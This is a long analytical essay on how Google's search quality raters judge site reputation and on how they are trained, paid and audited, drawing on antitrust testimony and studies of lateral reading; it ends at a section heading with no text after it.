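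In site reputation abuse, a website that has earned a reputation publishes a page supplied by an outsider, mainly so that the page will rank well in search results. Google's example is a supplement review on a news website. The review appears independent, but the supplement's maker wrote it. The page gets a Lowest rating even though a notice at the top discloses that advertisers write such articles.

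A rater can often see who wrote a page, but this definition also depends on why the website published it. Google allows advertising articles if they are meant to reach the publication's own readers. The same sponsored article could therefore be acceptable on one website and abuse on another, depending on a motive the rater can only guess. The rater has firmer grounds for judging the supplement review, because its author has an obvious conflict of interest and readers could mistake it for the newspaper's work.

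Google announced a change to its public policy on this practice in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (August 2026). The guidelines are eleven months older, so the definition raters use may no longer match the policy.

Sometimes a page contains content that the website never agreed to publish. In another of Google's examples, a page on the U.S. Green Building Council's website repeats the words "Buy Xanax" many times, with a link. A rater who researched the council would find a real organisation but learn nothing about the spammer.

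Google's guidelines call for a Lowest rating when a website uses made-up author profiles, such as AI-generated articles published under an invented name and an AI-generated portrait. Falsely claiming to be a medical professional also warrants Lowest, while claims that are only exaggerated get Low. A rater who searches for a doctor and finds nothing can't tell whether the doctor is invented or has just never published anything. Checking a register of licensed doctors would often answer this, but Google only mentions "verifiable credentials" and doesn't explain how to verify them.

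Raters may learn more from the rest of a website than from its description of its owners. One website in the guidelines introduces its owners as "rabbit lovers and breeders", but it has hundreds of articles built from a template, on a wide variety of subjects including human health.

### Encyclopedia articles

Some honest pages don't name an author. For encyclopedia articles, Google tells raters to determine E-E-A-T from the website's reputation, because they may not know who wrote the article.

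Most pages need only one strong attribute for a High rating, but an encyclopedia article needs two. The encyclopedia must have a very good reputation for accuracy and expertise, and the article must be well researched, with appropriate references. Google says that Wikipedia's reputation is generally good, but that no single author or organisation vouches for its articles, so raters have to check each one. A short Wikipedia article about baroque pearls gets Medium, while a detailed encyclopedia article about the American Civil War gets High, partly because of its citations. Factual errors are enough for a Low or Lowest rating.

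This is a sensible way to rate text with no known author, which raters of generated answers also have to do, but the rule has gaps. Google wants trustworthy references but doesn't tell raters to open them and check that they support the article, so a false sentence with a link to an excellent medical journal could pass. Google also explains how to rate Wikipedia articles on non-YMYL topics, but not medical or financial ones. Yet it relies on Wikipedia when it gives the Highest rating to a hospital's health page and a credit report website, which both cover YMYL topics.

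### Google's new emphasis on main content

Google revised its advice for website owners, *Creating Helpful, Reliable, People-First Content*, in October 2026. In a new sentence quoted by Schwartz, Google calls the quality of the main content one of the "most critical" factors in assessing a page, "beyond E-E-A-T". Google now also tells owners that raters consider the effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy of the content.

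The September 2025 edition had already given raters the same four attributes and called main content one of the most important considerations. Google has now told website owners about this emphasis, but that doesn't necessarily mean reputation counts for less than before.

It also makes sense for the advice page to stress content. Search Engine Roundtable explains that the page summarises ideas from the guidelines so that creators can assess their own work. They can quickly rewrite a thin article, but they can't honestly write the independent reviews that make up a reputation.

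For most pages, main content probably matters more than reputation. Most websites are neither famous nor notorious, so raters will find little about them and will have to choose between Low, Medium and High mainly by examining the page. But good content can't raise the rating of a website with a record of fraud. The jungle gym shop would still get Lowest if it added beautiful photographs and a thoughtful guide to playground safety.

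## How search raters are trained, tested and monitored

Google's rules on reputation matter only if raters follow them, but much less is public about the raters' work than about the rules. Google describes the rating programme in general terms. Google's Pandu Nayak answered more detailed questions about it under oath in an antitrust trial on 18 October 2023. A few raters have also described the job, but the confidentiality agreements they must sign limit what they can reveal.

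The trial was about whether Google had kept its dominance of search illegally. In its later remedies ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) said that exclusive distribution agreements had helped Google keep its monopoly. Lawyers at the trial also asked how far Google's quality depended on its huge store of users' clicks. Google called Nayak as its own witness, and its case was stronger if he stressed everything other than clicks, including the raters. Kenneth Dintzer, a lawyer for the government, had reason to stress how much the raters couldn't know. Nayak's answers are therefore especially useful where he agreed with Dintzer.

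### The entry test

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023), Nayak says that Google expects raters to read the manual, "understand it, internalize it, and take a test on it".

*I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, by Cyrus Shepard, gives the fullest description of the test. Shepard works in search engine optimisation, which means helping websites rank higher, and he applied to see whether he could get the job. Applicants needed a high school education, language skills and a computer, and had to pass a series of tests. He first tried without studying and failed. He then took about two weeks, on and off, to study for the tests and pass them all. He says that most people need a week or more and that many never pass.

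Shepard's employer gave applicants plenty of study material and practice tests besides the guidelines. He thought this was the most valuable part of the experience, and he says that rating taught him to look at pages differently. Someone in his profession might see headings full of search terms and think a page could rank highly, when an ordinary visitor would see a mediocre page covered in spammy advertisements. This is one person's impression, and he already admired the guidelines. It also concerns things anyone can see on the page, so it is weak evidence of whether the training makes people better at investigating a publisher.

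The test seems hard to pass, which is some evidence that raters know the rules. It can show whether an applicant knows that credible reports of fraud call for the Lowest rating. It could also include researching a website whose reputation the examiners already know, though Shepard doesn't say that it does. But applicants have good reason to be thorough, and Shepard was allowed days to finish the test, while a rater at work has minutes and may already have rated dozens of pages that day.

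Shepard's case also suggests that the vendor did little to screen for conflicts of interest. He made his living from search rankings, and he doubts that anyone involved in hiring him knew. He could not promote a client's page, since no single rating can do that. But the guidelines tell raters to be sceptical of sources with a conflict of interest, so it is odd if nobody asked the raters about their own conflicts.

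Training continues after the test, at least in that Google revises the manual, sometimes to deal with problems it has found in its results. In 2017, for example, it gave raters more detailed examples of low-quality pages.

### Turning ratings into a score out of 100

Nayak testified that Google combines the ratings that raters submit into an information satisfaction (IS) score, which runs from 0 to 100. He called it the company's most important measure of search quality.

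According to Nayak, the score has two main elements, which are whether the results are relevant and whether they come from reliable sources. Google also tracks a separate page quality metric, which he described as a measure of reliability, and sets yearly goals for improving both metrics. Reputation research should affect the page quality metric and the reliability element of IS. He didn't say how much weight reliability has in IS, so we can't calculate how far the score would fall if every rater stopped researching reputation.

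Google's raters also score the results of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Nayak guessed that Google had led Bing by three or four IS points at various times, which is roughly six to eight times the half point or so at which he valued Wikipedia.

#### What a "test" is

Google's count of 719,326 search quality tests in 2023 is a much less direct measure of the raters' work than it seems. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records an afternoon session in which Dintzer asked about a similar number for an earlier year, 616,386, and Nayak explained what Google was counting.

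Google keeps sets of sample queries, and Nayak gave 15,000 queries as a typical size. Raters score the results for every query in a set, and Google stores the ratings. To test an idea for improving the ranking, an engineer runs the same queries through the altered system. Raters will already have scored most of the results, though the order may have changed, so Google can reuse those ratings. It sends only the unrated results to raters and then calculates a new IS score. Nayak said that an experiment usually needs few or no new ratings, which is why Google can run so many.

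Side-by-side experiments require people to judge both versions every time. Nayak said this makes them slower and is why Google runs fewer of them. Experiments on live traffic need more approval, and Rijo puts their number at only 16,871 in 2023.

Storing ratings increases both the value of good research and the harm from bad research. If a rater gives a fraudulent shop's page a High rating without looking up the shop, Google may reuse that rating each time an experiment brings up the page. Stored ratings can also become outdated. A shop may start cheating its customers after a careful rater has found nothing wrong with it, or a lottery site may take over an education group's old address. Nayak didn't say in this exchange how long Google keeps a rating before asking for a new one.

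#### Does a higher score mean better search?

Google tested whether IS measures anything that users care about. Nayak described a study of how people's use of search changed when IS fell by one point. The size of the effect is secret, but he said that people used search more when IS was higher, even though they wouldn't have noticed any particular change. The researchers found a linear relationship between IS and growth in use, but warned that it might not hold for changes larger than those they had tested.

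Under cross-examination, Nayak accepted that a system with a high IS score might not be better for actual users, then cited this study as evidence that IS usually tracks how helpful search is to users as a whole. The study is fairly good evidence for the ratings in general, but something else Nayak said makes it much weaker evidence for the part that depends on reputation.

Google has found that page quality is slightly negatively correlated with clicks, so small improvements in quality tend to produce worse results in its live experiments. Nayak gave clickbait as a reason. If Google moves a page with a sensational headline further down, some users look for it anyway, and this counts as a loss in the experiment. He argued that Google therefore needed raters as well as clicks.

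That is a good argument for having raters, but it also makes them harder to check. If good pages always attracted more clicks, Google could investigate raters whose judgements didn't match the clicks, but this doesn't work where users reliably click on the worse page. Long-term use of search might be a better guide, but the study related use to the whole IS score, so relevance alone could have produced most of the effect.

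### What raters know about the subject

Dintzer asked Nayak about a user who searches for how to hang a 500-pound picture. The user may have done something similar before, while the rater may not know which instructions are good. Nayak agreed. He said that raters should imagine themselves as a typical user, who has probably never hung one either and would need the steps explained. An expert might want something more advanced.

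Dintzer also showed him a slide from a 2019 presentation to Google's search staff, with a heading about rapid progress putting a strain on evaluation. The slide said that users may have hours or years of experience with a topic, while raters have "only a few minutes to grasp the topic". This worry is reasonable because almost anyone can spot an improvement when a search engine makes obvious mistakes, but as the results get better, the remaining differences may be noticeable only to knowledgeable people.

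Nayak's defence works well for Needs Met ratings, which are supposed to reflect what an ordinary searcher wants. Google's overview of the programme likewise says that raters help it measure how people are likely to experience its results. The defence works less well for Page Quality. A typical parent shopping for a jungle gym probably wouldn't look for news reports about the shop, which is why Google requires the rater to do so. One job can require a rater to find out more than the typical user knows in order to rate quality, and also to think like someone who may know very little in order to rate usefulness.

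Google's choices about how to run experiments can also affect the scores, however careful the raters are. In its trial slides, the US Department of Justice (2023) quoted Edward Fox, an expert witness for Google, as saying that Google had decided some years earlier to do all its rater experiments with mobile results. The scores therefore did not directly measure the quality of desktop search. The government argued that this understated Bing's quality, because Bing did better on desktop computers.

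### Ratings as training data

Google uses ratings to train parts of its search engine as well as to test it. Marie Haynes' *What we know about Google's quality raters* dates the guidelines' public acknowledgement of the training use to July 2022. In testimony the following year, Nayak explained how Google uses ratings to train three of its ranking models.

- RankBrain, which Google launched in 2015, estimates how relevant a page is to a query and may adjust the scores of the top 20 or 30 results.
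- DeepRank also scores relevance, but takes more account of the order and context of words.
- RankEmbed represents queries and pages as points in a mathematical space and retrieves the pages closest to the query. A later version, RankEmbedBERT, is better at understanding language.

Nayak said that all three use both IS data and records of what people searched for and clicked on. Google trains RankBrain and RankEmbedBERT mostly on the search records, then adjusts them using the ratings, a step called fine-tuning. When Dintzer asked whether Google could train RankBrain on ratings alone, Nayak said it couldn't.

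Other evidence from the case suggests that ratings have a wider influence. The Justice Department's slides say that Google trains "the ranking integration" on rating data for two more systems, QBST and Term Weighting. Notes on the department's website about the work of a Google engineer identified as HJ say that Google creates most of its ranking signals by regression, which means fitting a formula to data such as a page's content, users' clicks and raters' labels. PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy*, which covers the 2025 ruling on remedies, reports that RankEmbed uses 70 days of search logs as well as raters' scores.

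Shepard adds that Google uses ratings to evaluate and train experimental features, such as its AI-powered search. He presents this as something Google has made public, and doesn't claim to have seen it as a rater.

Nayak said that Google treats the output of the three models as additional signals, which it balances against others, including signals of page quality. Training the models on raters' judgements therefore doesn't mean that raters decide the order of the results. When Nayak described training on IS data, he didn't separate judgements about relevance from judgements about reliability. So it's clear that the models learn from raters, but not how much they learn from reputation research.

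A model could learn only a limited amount from that research. Suppose raters give a hundred fraudulent shops the Lowest rating because of complaints on other websites. A model given only the query and the text of each shop's page has no access to the complaints, so it can learn only what the pages have in common, such as huge discounts or clumsy English. Ratings based on lateral reading would therefore train the model to read vertically, and it might mark down an honest shop with clumsy English. Google also uses signals from outside the page, such as links from other websites, which could reduce this problem.

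A Google newsletter shown at the trial says that DeepRank seems able to learn the language skills and common sense that raters use to "guesstimate relevance", but not the vast knowledge of the world it would need to capture what users prefer. "Guesstimate" seems a fair word for judging a result after a few minutes with the topic. Reputation research is supposed to reduce the guessing, provided that raters have time to do it.

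### Time and pay

Google requires raters to research reputation on every Page Quality task and makes no exception when time is short. This is hard to reconcile with its other instructions. Raters should research a page's claims only as far as "the task time allows", and should give their best judgement and move on rather than "struggle" with a rating.

The exception covers the accuracy of the claims, not the publisher's reputation, so the instructions don't strictly contradict each other. But raters have to fit both kinds of research into the same few minutes, and nobody could do all of it thoroughly in five. A conscientious rater of a medical article would read it, identify the website's owner and the author, search for both, consider whether the sources are independent and expert, and then check the article's main claims. For a shop, the rater would also try out the cart and read as many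 customer reviews as possible.

The guidelines mention the task time but don't say how long it is. The slide about "a few minutes" is the best public clue from inside Google, but it was about understanding a query's topic and wasn't an official time allowance for Page Quality tasks. Shepard gives no task times. This isn't evidence that there were no limits, because his confidentiality agreement allowed him to discuss only common knowledge in his industry and what he knew from his own skills and experience.

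Shepard says he earned about $15 an hour for part-time work, with virtually no benefits, which matches the union's account. He thought the required hours made the job hard to combine with another one for long.

Even at that wage, reputation research is expensive on a large scale. Suppose Google wanted Page Quality ratings for ten results on each of 15,000 queries, and reputation research took three minutes per page. If no page appeared twice, this would take 7,500 hours and cost $112,500 in wages, before the vendor's fee. The real figure would be lower because popular websites appear in the results for many queries, but Google would still have a reason to reuse ratings and limit the time for each task.

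The effect on raters depends on how vendors treat a task that runs over its allotted time. If a vendor pays only for the allotted time, a rater who keeps reading reviews beyond it is not paid for the extra work. If it pays for every minute but monitors speed, careful raters may look inefficient. In its public descriptions of the programme, Google doesn't say which method vendors use, and neither does Shepard.

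Shepard also doesn't say whether anyone sent his ratings back with corrections or scored him for accuracy. A vendor almost certainly needs some such system to manage a large workforce, but without details we can't tell whether it rewards careful research or just quick, conventional answers. Shepard's job ended with the Appen contract in 2024, and Google lost much of whatever Appen's raters had learned from feedback.

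### When a rater can't decide

Under Google's guidelines, raters who can't decide between two Page Quality ratings use the lower one. If they can't decide among three, they use the middle one.

The rule saves time and prevents raters from breaking ties according to temperament. Without it, an optimist might always choose High and a pessimist Medium, even if they had noticed the same things about the page. Google hires raters for their judgement, but when they cannot decide, the rule gives them a procedure that a computer could follow. Meisner, Duffy and Ziewitz's *The labor of search engine evaluation* (2022) raises a broader question about this kind of standardisation. It describes search quality raters as contingent workers who supply a "human check" on algorithms, and asks in its subtitle whether such work makes algorithms more human or humans more algorithmic.

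The rule also makes agreement between raters harder to interpret. The table uses a hypothetical example in which a large group of raters scores the same page on a scale without half-steps. Some are torn between Medium and High, and the rest are sure the page deserves High. The table compares how often two raters picked at random would give the same rating if the undecided ones tossed a coin, and if they followed Google's rule and chose Medium.

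| Raters who are undecided | Agreement with coin tosses | Agreement with Google's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 75% | 58% |
| 9 in 10 | 51% | 82% |
| All | 50% | 100% |

When only a few raters are undecided, the rule lowers agreement because it makes them all give the opposite rating from their confident colleagues. Once more than two thirds are undecided, it raises agreement. If nobody can decide, everyone gives the same rating, so a supervisor who saw only the ratings might mistake the hardest of the three pages for the easiest.

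(The result would be different if the confident raters were sure of Medium. The rule would then produce perfect agreement however many raters were undecided.)

The rule could also work against obscure websites, even though Google says that finding no reputation information about a small website isn't a sign of low quality. Suppose a rater is torn between Medium and High for two equally good articles, one from a famous hospital and one from a small clinic. The rater finds praise for the hospital and chooses High. The rater finds nothing written about the clinic, so is still undecided and, under the rule, has to choose Medium.

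This may not matter much when Google compares two versions of its search engine, because the rule applies to both. It would matter if one version showed more small websites, because raters would be undecided about more of its results and so give them the lower rating.

### Checking the score and checking the research

Google doesn't appear to have published how often raters agree about a website's reputation, or to have described any check that they did the searches. The guidelines require raters to search, and Google's published statistics give the number of experiments and launches. Google or its vendors may well monitor raters closely in private, but outsiders have no evidence of this, and the confidentiality agreements would keep it from the public.

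An employer could audit a rater's score or the research behind it. To audit the score, it would compare the rating with other people's ratings of the same page, or with an answer it already knows. Employers commonly make the second comparison by slipping gold items, which are tasks with known answers, into a rater's ordinary work. To audit the research, the employer would look at what the rater searched for, which pages they opened, whether the sources were independent, and whether what they found justified the rating.

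Auditing scores is cheaper, but it's a poor way to tell whether raters research reputation, because the research doesn't change the rating of most pages. A rater who searches for an ordinary recipe site and finds nothing will give it the same rating as a rater who didn't search. Suppose reputation would change the rating of one page in twenty. A rater who never researched it but made no other mistakes would still give the right rating 95% of the time. An audit with a 90% pass mark would probably miss the problem, even though the misrated pages would include the fraudulent shops that the research is meant to catch.

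An employer could improve the odds of catching poor reputation research by choosing gold items that look fine but have a terrible reputation, like the jungle gym shop. Raters who gave such a page a High rating would almost certainly have skipped the search or done it badly. The employer would still be checking only the score, and the method would work only while raters didn't recognise the items. The jungle gym shop itself couldn't be used, since every rater is supposed to have read about it in the guidelines.

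A rater can research a shop's reputation carefully and still give its page the wrong score. They might find only praise, for example, because the owner had posted fake reviews on several sites. Another rater might skip the research and correctly rate the page Lowest, but only because they disliked the shop's logo. An audit that checked only scores would favour the second rater over the first. Auditing the research would reverse that, and might also show that Google's instructions needed a better warning about fake reviews.

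Google already collects some material that could help with such an audit. Page Quality tasks have a grid for notes, and in side-by-side experiments raters explain their choice. A note that names a newspaper article and summarises its findings is quite convincing evidence that the rater searched, but a note of just "good reputation" is almost worthless. The guidelines also tell raters to search on Google, so it might be possible to record their queries. This would show that a rater searched but not that they understood the results, and some raters would reasonably object to having their browsing watched.

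Agreement between raters is a particularly bad test of their research when most of them are in a hurry. Suppose five people rate the same shop. Four glance at its star rating and choose High. The fifth reads on, finds credible reports that the shop takes money and sends nothing, and chooses Lowest. If the vendor scored raters on agreement with the majority, the fifth would lose marks despite being the only one who did the job properly. Someone at the vendor would have to read the reports to find out who was right.

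## Experiments on whether looking up a source improves judgement

Making sure that raters search is worthwhile only if searching improves their judgement. The studies here tested fact-checkers, historians, students and members of the public, not search raters. People who search skilfully judge sources much better than people who only read the page itself, and a few hours of lessons can teach some of the skill. But in five experiments on news, asking people to search without teaching them how made them more likely to believe false stories.

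### How fact-checkers look up a source

*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), the research behind the term "lateral reading", compared how 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford University evaluated live websites. Participants could go anywhere on the web, and the researchers asked them to think aloud while doing whatever they normally would. The journal version, *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, appeared in 2019.

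In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members, and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's website has an official-looking logo, and its article on bullying has an abstract and references.

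All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians did not choose between the two, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College. Seven historians mentioned the College's references, mostly as a reason to trust its article. The references included real journals, but the historians could not judge the organisation from the journals it cited.

The fact-checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, while nine students never left it. One fact-checker stayed for eight seconds, searched for the College's name and read about it on Wikipedia. When he went back to the article, he noticed its advice that "no group should be singled out" and recognised it as an argument against programmes to protect gay pupils. He said he would never have known that from the article alone. A rater who studied the article before researching the College might need to reread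 it.

In another task, participants evaluated an article on minimumwage.com arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and its owner, the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. All the fact-checkers discovered the firm's role, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Only six historians and 40% of the students did, even though the researchers prompted anyone who got stuck to find out who was behind the site.

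One fact-checker's route shows how the method works:

1. She looked at the article for six seconds, then opened the "About" page, which named the institute.
2. She opened the institute's own "About" page, found it "profoundly not helpful", and searched for the institute's name.
3. She skipped the first four results and chose SourceWatch, a website about lobbying and front groups, which said that a public relations firm had created the institute.
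4. She opened the radio report that SourceWatch cited and searched within it for the institute's name, to check that it supported the claim.

This took a little over two minutes. She used the site's description of itself only to find a name to search for, as Google tells raters to do.

A historian with a doctorate tried the same thing and found nothing useful. She typed the site's name as separate words, without quotation marks, and got a page of results that all came from the organisation she was investigating. She added "conservative?", got another useless page, and went back to reading the website. Google's sample search for raters, `"minimumwage.com" -site:minimumwage.com`, would at least have removed that site's own pages. She didn't know how to do such a search, which suggests that the guidelines are right to spell them out, even if they may look obvious.

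#### Choosing among the results

The fact-checkers were also more careful about which search results they opened, which Wineburg and McGrew call "click restraint". This was clearest when they asked participants to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine school students who sued California over teacher tenure. The answer was David Welch, a technology entrepreneur.

The students found Welch's name fastest, in 1 minute 42 seconds on average, against 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact-checkers. One student took it from a website run by a teachers' union that opposed the lawsuit, and didn't comment on the site's slant. A fact-checker spent nearly 20 seconds reading the results page before clicking. She skipped the first three results, which were all connected with Welch's organisation, and the union's site, then opened three news articles and Wikipedia.

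On a scale from 0 to 4, the fact-checkers' answers scored 3.6 and the students' 2.3. However, the scale gave more points for finding the name in a reputable source and confirming it elsewhere. The student who relied on the union's website had the right answer. The scores therefore partly reflect the researchers' sensible view of good method, not just how many answers were right.

#### What the comparison can't settle

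Wineburg and McGrew didn't assign anyone to read laterally, so they can't separate the effect of the habit from that of fact-checkers' other knowledge. They say lateral reading depends on knowing about sources and how search engines work. The fact-checker who chose the fifth result recognised it as useful. Someone without that knowledge could open just as many tabs and learn much less.

The groups were also small, and two of the ten historians worked much like fact-checkers. Two of the websites in the bullying and wage tasks looked more neutral than they were, which gave an advantage to anyone who left them. On a website as neutral as it looked, a person who never left might reach the same conclusion as one who did. McGrew's *Internet or Archive?* later compared the same three kinds of people as they researched a disputed historical claim, and identified successful approaches among historians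 as well as fact-checkers, perhaps because historians search better in their own field.

### Teaching the skill

Experiments with lessons are better evidence that looking up a source itself helps, because researchers can compare similar people with and without training. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested six lessons of about an hour each in government classes across an urban school district. They randomly assigned whole classes, with 271 students in classes that had the lessons and 228 in ordinary ones. The teachers also received training.

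Students who took the lessons did twice as well as before on a test of spotting dubious websites, according to Stanford's account of the study, *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022). They still earned only half the possible points, so they must have started with about a quarter. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, paid for the study.

According to their supplementary materials, Wineburg and colleagues asked students the same questions before and after the lessons, but about different web pages. For example, each test used a different website about climate change from an organisation sponsored by fossil fuel companies. This shows that the skill carried over to unfamiliar websites, but not whether it would carry over to a different sort of task.

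The team had first tried the lessons on 441 students at another school. They learned mainly to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, so they spent more of the time on lateral reading. Google may have a similar problem, because its raters have to learn reputation research along with everything else in the manual.

#### Brodsky's college course

Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, studied 230 first-year students at a public university with open admissions, a more ordinary group than Stanford's undergraduates. In a civics course, 136 of them had six class sessions on fact-checking and three homework assignments. The other 94 had the usual lessons from the same four instructors. The researchers compared existing classes instead of assigning students at random, but the two groups started with almost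 identical scores.

Students judged four pieces of online content and explained their reasoning. They got 1 point for only reacting to the content, 3 for searching elsewhere but reaching a poor conclusion, and 4 for searching and judging correctly. The average score rose from 1.21 to 2.22 for students who had the lessons and fell from 1.22 to 1.15 for the others. The final gap between the groups was almost one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a teaching experiment. But students who had the lessons earned full marks on only about one problem in four, and 39% didn't earn full marks on any.

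Participants did worst on the type of problem that is most like reputation research. After the lessons, 44% got full marks for judging a news story, but only 14% did for judging material from an interest group, such as a video about coal from the National Mining Association. Someone can check a news story by looking for other coverage or a published fact-check, but to judge the video they have to find out who made it and work out how the maker's interests might affect it.

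The scores may slightly understate what students did, because a student who searched but didn't mention it in the written explanation would have lost marks. Asking students directly about their searching would have been much less accurate, though. Before the lessons, the average student claimed to use lateral reading between "sometimes" and "often", yet only 7% had searched and judged correctly on even one problem. After the lessons, students who succeeded on at least one problem didn't report using it more than those who succeeded on none. So a vendor would learn very little by just asking its raters whether they researched reputation.

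#### Shorter courses and lasting effects

Lateral reading can be taught online, which matters for a workforce spread around the world. In *Lateral reading* (2021), 87 college students took four one-hour online modules, and the number who read laterally rose from 3 to 67. *Associations Between Online Instruction in Lateral Reading Strategies and Fact-Checking COVID-19 News* (2021) describes another online course, which also improved its 221 students' use of the technique. Those who completed more assignments and had better reading comprehension used it more.

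The researchers who ran the school district study have since produced a shorter version of its lessons for a college course. They explain in the Digital Inquiry Group's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking* that it has six short online modules closely tied to the course's subject. The lessons took 150 minutes in total, according to Daily Legal News (2025).

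Much less is certain about how long the effects last. Brodsky and colleagues gave their final test in week 10 of the semester, two weeks after the last lessons, and left lasting effects for later research. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* studied 2,278 Canadian pupils and tested 994 of them again after a delay. Even excellent results on a delayed test wouldn't show whether a rater still searches carefully on the thousandth page, because by then the rater may remember the method but have learned that most searches don't change the rating.

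### Tips and money

Rating is a job, so raters have a reason to search that students don't. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, tested whether money or advice did more to improve people's judgement. Participants, recruited online in Britain, each rated the scientific validity of one Facebook post and could look things up first. Some saw a pop-up with tips on lateral reading and click restraint. Others could double their £0.70 fee by correctly judging whether the post was valid.

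In the first experiment, with 2,384 people, neither made much difference to the proportion who judged correctly. It was 78% with no help, 78% with the tips and 80% with the bonus. The second experiment, with 3,003 people, used only posts from sources that most participants didn't know, and included a group who had both the tips and the bonus:

| Group | Judged correctly | Median time on the post |
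|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.6% | 33 seconds |
| Tips | 66.2% | 34 seconds |
| Bonus | 71.2% | 48 seconds |
| Tips and bonus | 72.9% | 58 seconds |

More people searched when given the tips than when offered the bonus, but the bonus improved accuracy more, so an employer that counted searches would have chosen the less effective method. Panizza and colleagues suggest that the tips may have been too brief to teach people to search well, or that people ignored results that contradicted their existing views. People offered the bonus also spent longer on the post and probably thought harder about it.

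In both experiments, people who said they had used the techniques gave more accurate ratings. But they had chosen to use them, so they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some also exaggerated what they had done. Among people who got no help in the second experiment, 22% of those who said they had used the techniques hadn't left the page.

People's existing opinions of a source affected both their ratings and whether they searched. Two posts in the first experiment covered the same science in similar words. 91% of participants correctly judged the BBC News post valid, compared with 77% for the post from the Daily Mail, a newspaper that most participants distrusted. Of those who saw the tips, 20% used the techniques on posts from unknown sources and 7% on posts from trusted ones. A rater who already respects a website may skip the search for the same reason, so Google's requirement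 to research every site is useful.

Panizza and colleagues paid every participant, including the group with no help, and the extra accuracy came from a bonus for the right answer. The experiments therefore don't show that pay alone makes raters accurate. An employer can only offer such a bonus on tasks where it knows the answer, and paying raters by the hour or by the task doesn't give them the same incentive. The two experiments used only 15 posts in total, so a few unusual ones could have affected the results.

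### When searching makes people believe false news

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication. Participants could call an article true, call it false or misleading, or say they couldn't tell. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common answer counted as correct.

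In two of the experiments, the researchers asked one group to search online before judging and compared it with another group that they hadn't asked. In the other three, people judged an article, then searched and judged it again. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often people rated an article as true:

| Study | Comparison | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
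| 1. Recent news | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Recent news | Before and after | +7.1 | +2.1* |
| 3. The same articles months later | Before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Covid-19 news | Before and after | +6.7 | +3.0* |
| 5. Recent news, with tracking of Google searches | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 |

\* Not statistically significant.

Searching increased belief in false articles in all five studies. In the second study, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. Searching later made almost no difference in the third study, even though fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear.

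Searching mostly seems to have made people more willing to believe whatever they had read. That can still help an ordinary reader. If 90 of 100 articles are true, the effects in study 1 would lead someone to believe six or seven more of the true articles and about 0.5 more of the 10 false ones. But reputation research is mainly supposed to catch the few bad sites among many ordinary ones, and if searching makes raters more trusting in general, it will help least with those bad sites.

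#### Search results with only poor sources

Aslett and colleagues explain the result partly by "data voids", topics on which a search engine returns little reliable material. A false story may use a phrase that serious newspapers don't. A reader who searches for that phrase finds other websites repeating the story and may mistake them for independent confirmation.

In study 5, a browser extension recorded participants' Google searches and the first ten results. The researchers classified the sources using scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. When people searched about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable source, compared with 15% for true articles. The increase in belief was concentrated among people who got poor results.

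People who saw only very reliable sources were neither more nor less likely to believe false articles than people who hadn't searched, so even good results at most prevented harm. The researchers didn't assign the results at random, so these comparisons can't prove that poor results caused the mistaken beliefs. People who write bad searches may differ from other people in other ways.

The wording of the search greatly affected the results. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable result, but 63% of searches with the full phrase did. People with weaker digital skills were more likely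 to copy the headline or address.

Excluding a website with Google's `-site:` operator would solve only part of this problem. When Aslett and colleagues left the original article out of the results, 57% of the searches that copied a headline or address still returned an unreliable source. A rater could still find praise from the website's allies. Google's rule that finding nothing about a small website is neutral wouldn't help a rater who has found such praise.

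#### How far the result goes

The researchers gave participants brief instructions on searching but didn't teach them how to judge sources. They note that courses in lateral reading teach much more, and they call for further tests of that teaching. Their result is strong evidence against just telling people to "look it up", but it isn't evidence that the fact-checkers' method fails.

Their participants were also judging whether an article's main claim was true, whereas raters doing reputation research look for what other people think of the publisher. Searching for the name of a website that regularly invents stories might turn up its record, even if a search for the latest story finds only copies. But searching for a claim can make readers more likely to believe a true story from a disreputable website. In study 5, searching increased belief in true articles from low-quality sources by 23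 points, compared with 9 for mainstream ones. If those readers had looked up the publisher instead, they might well have rejected a true story.

It is also uncertain which articles were false. Agreement between the fact-checkers was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers repeated the analysis using only false articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. Searching still increased belief, but the effect on the true-or-false measure was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they rechecked. The general pattern is more convincing than any one study because it appeared with different participants and designs.

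The experiments ran from late 2019 to late 2021, and search results have changed since. Aslett and colleagues mention Google's warnings about searches with no credible results as a possible remedy that needs more testing. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results, but warning banners may backfire* gives a reason for caution about such warnings.

### Students, survey participants and paid raters

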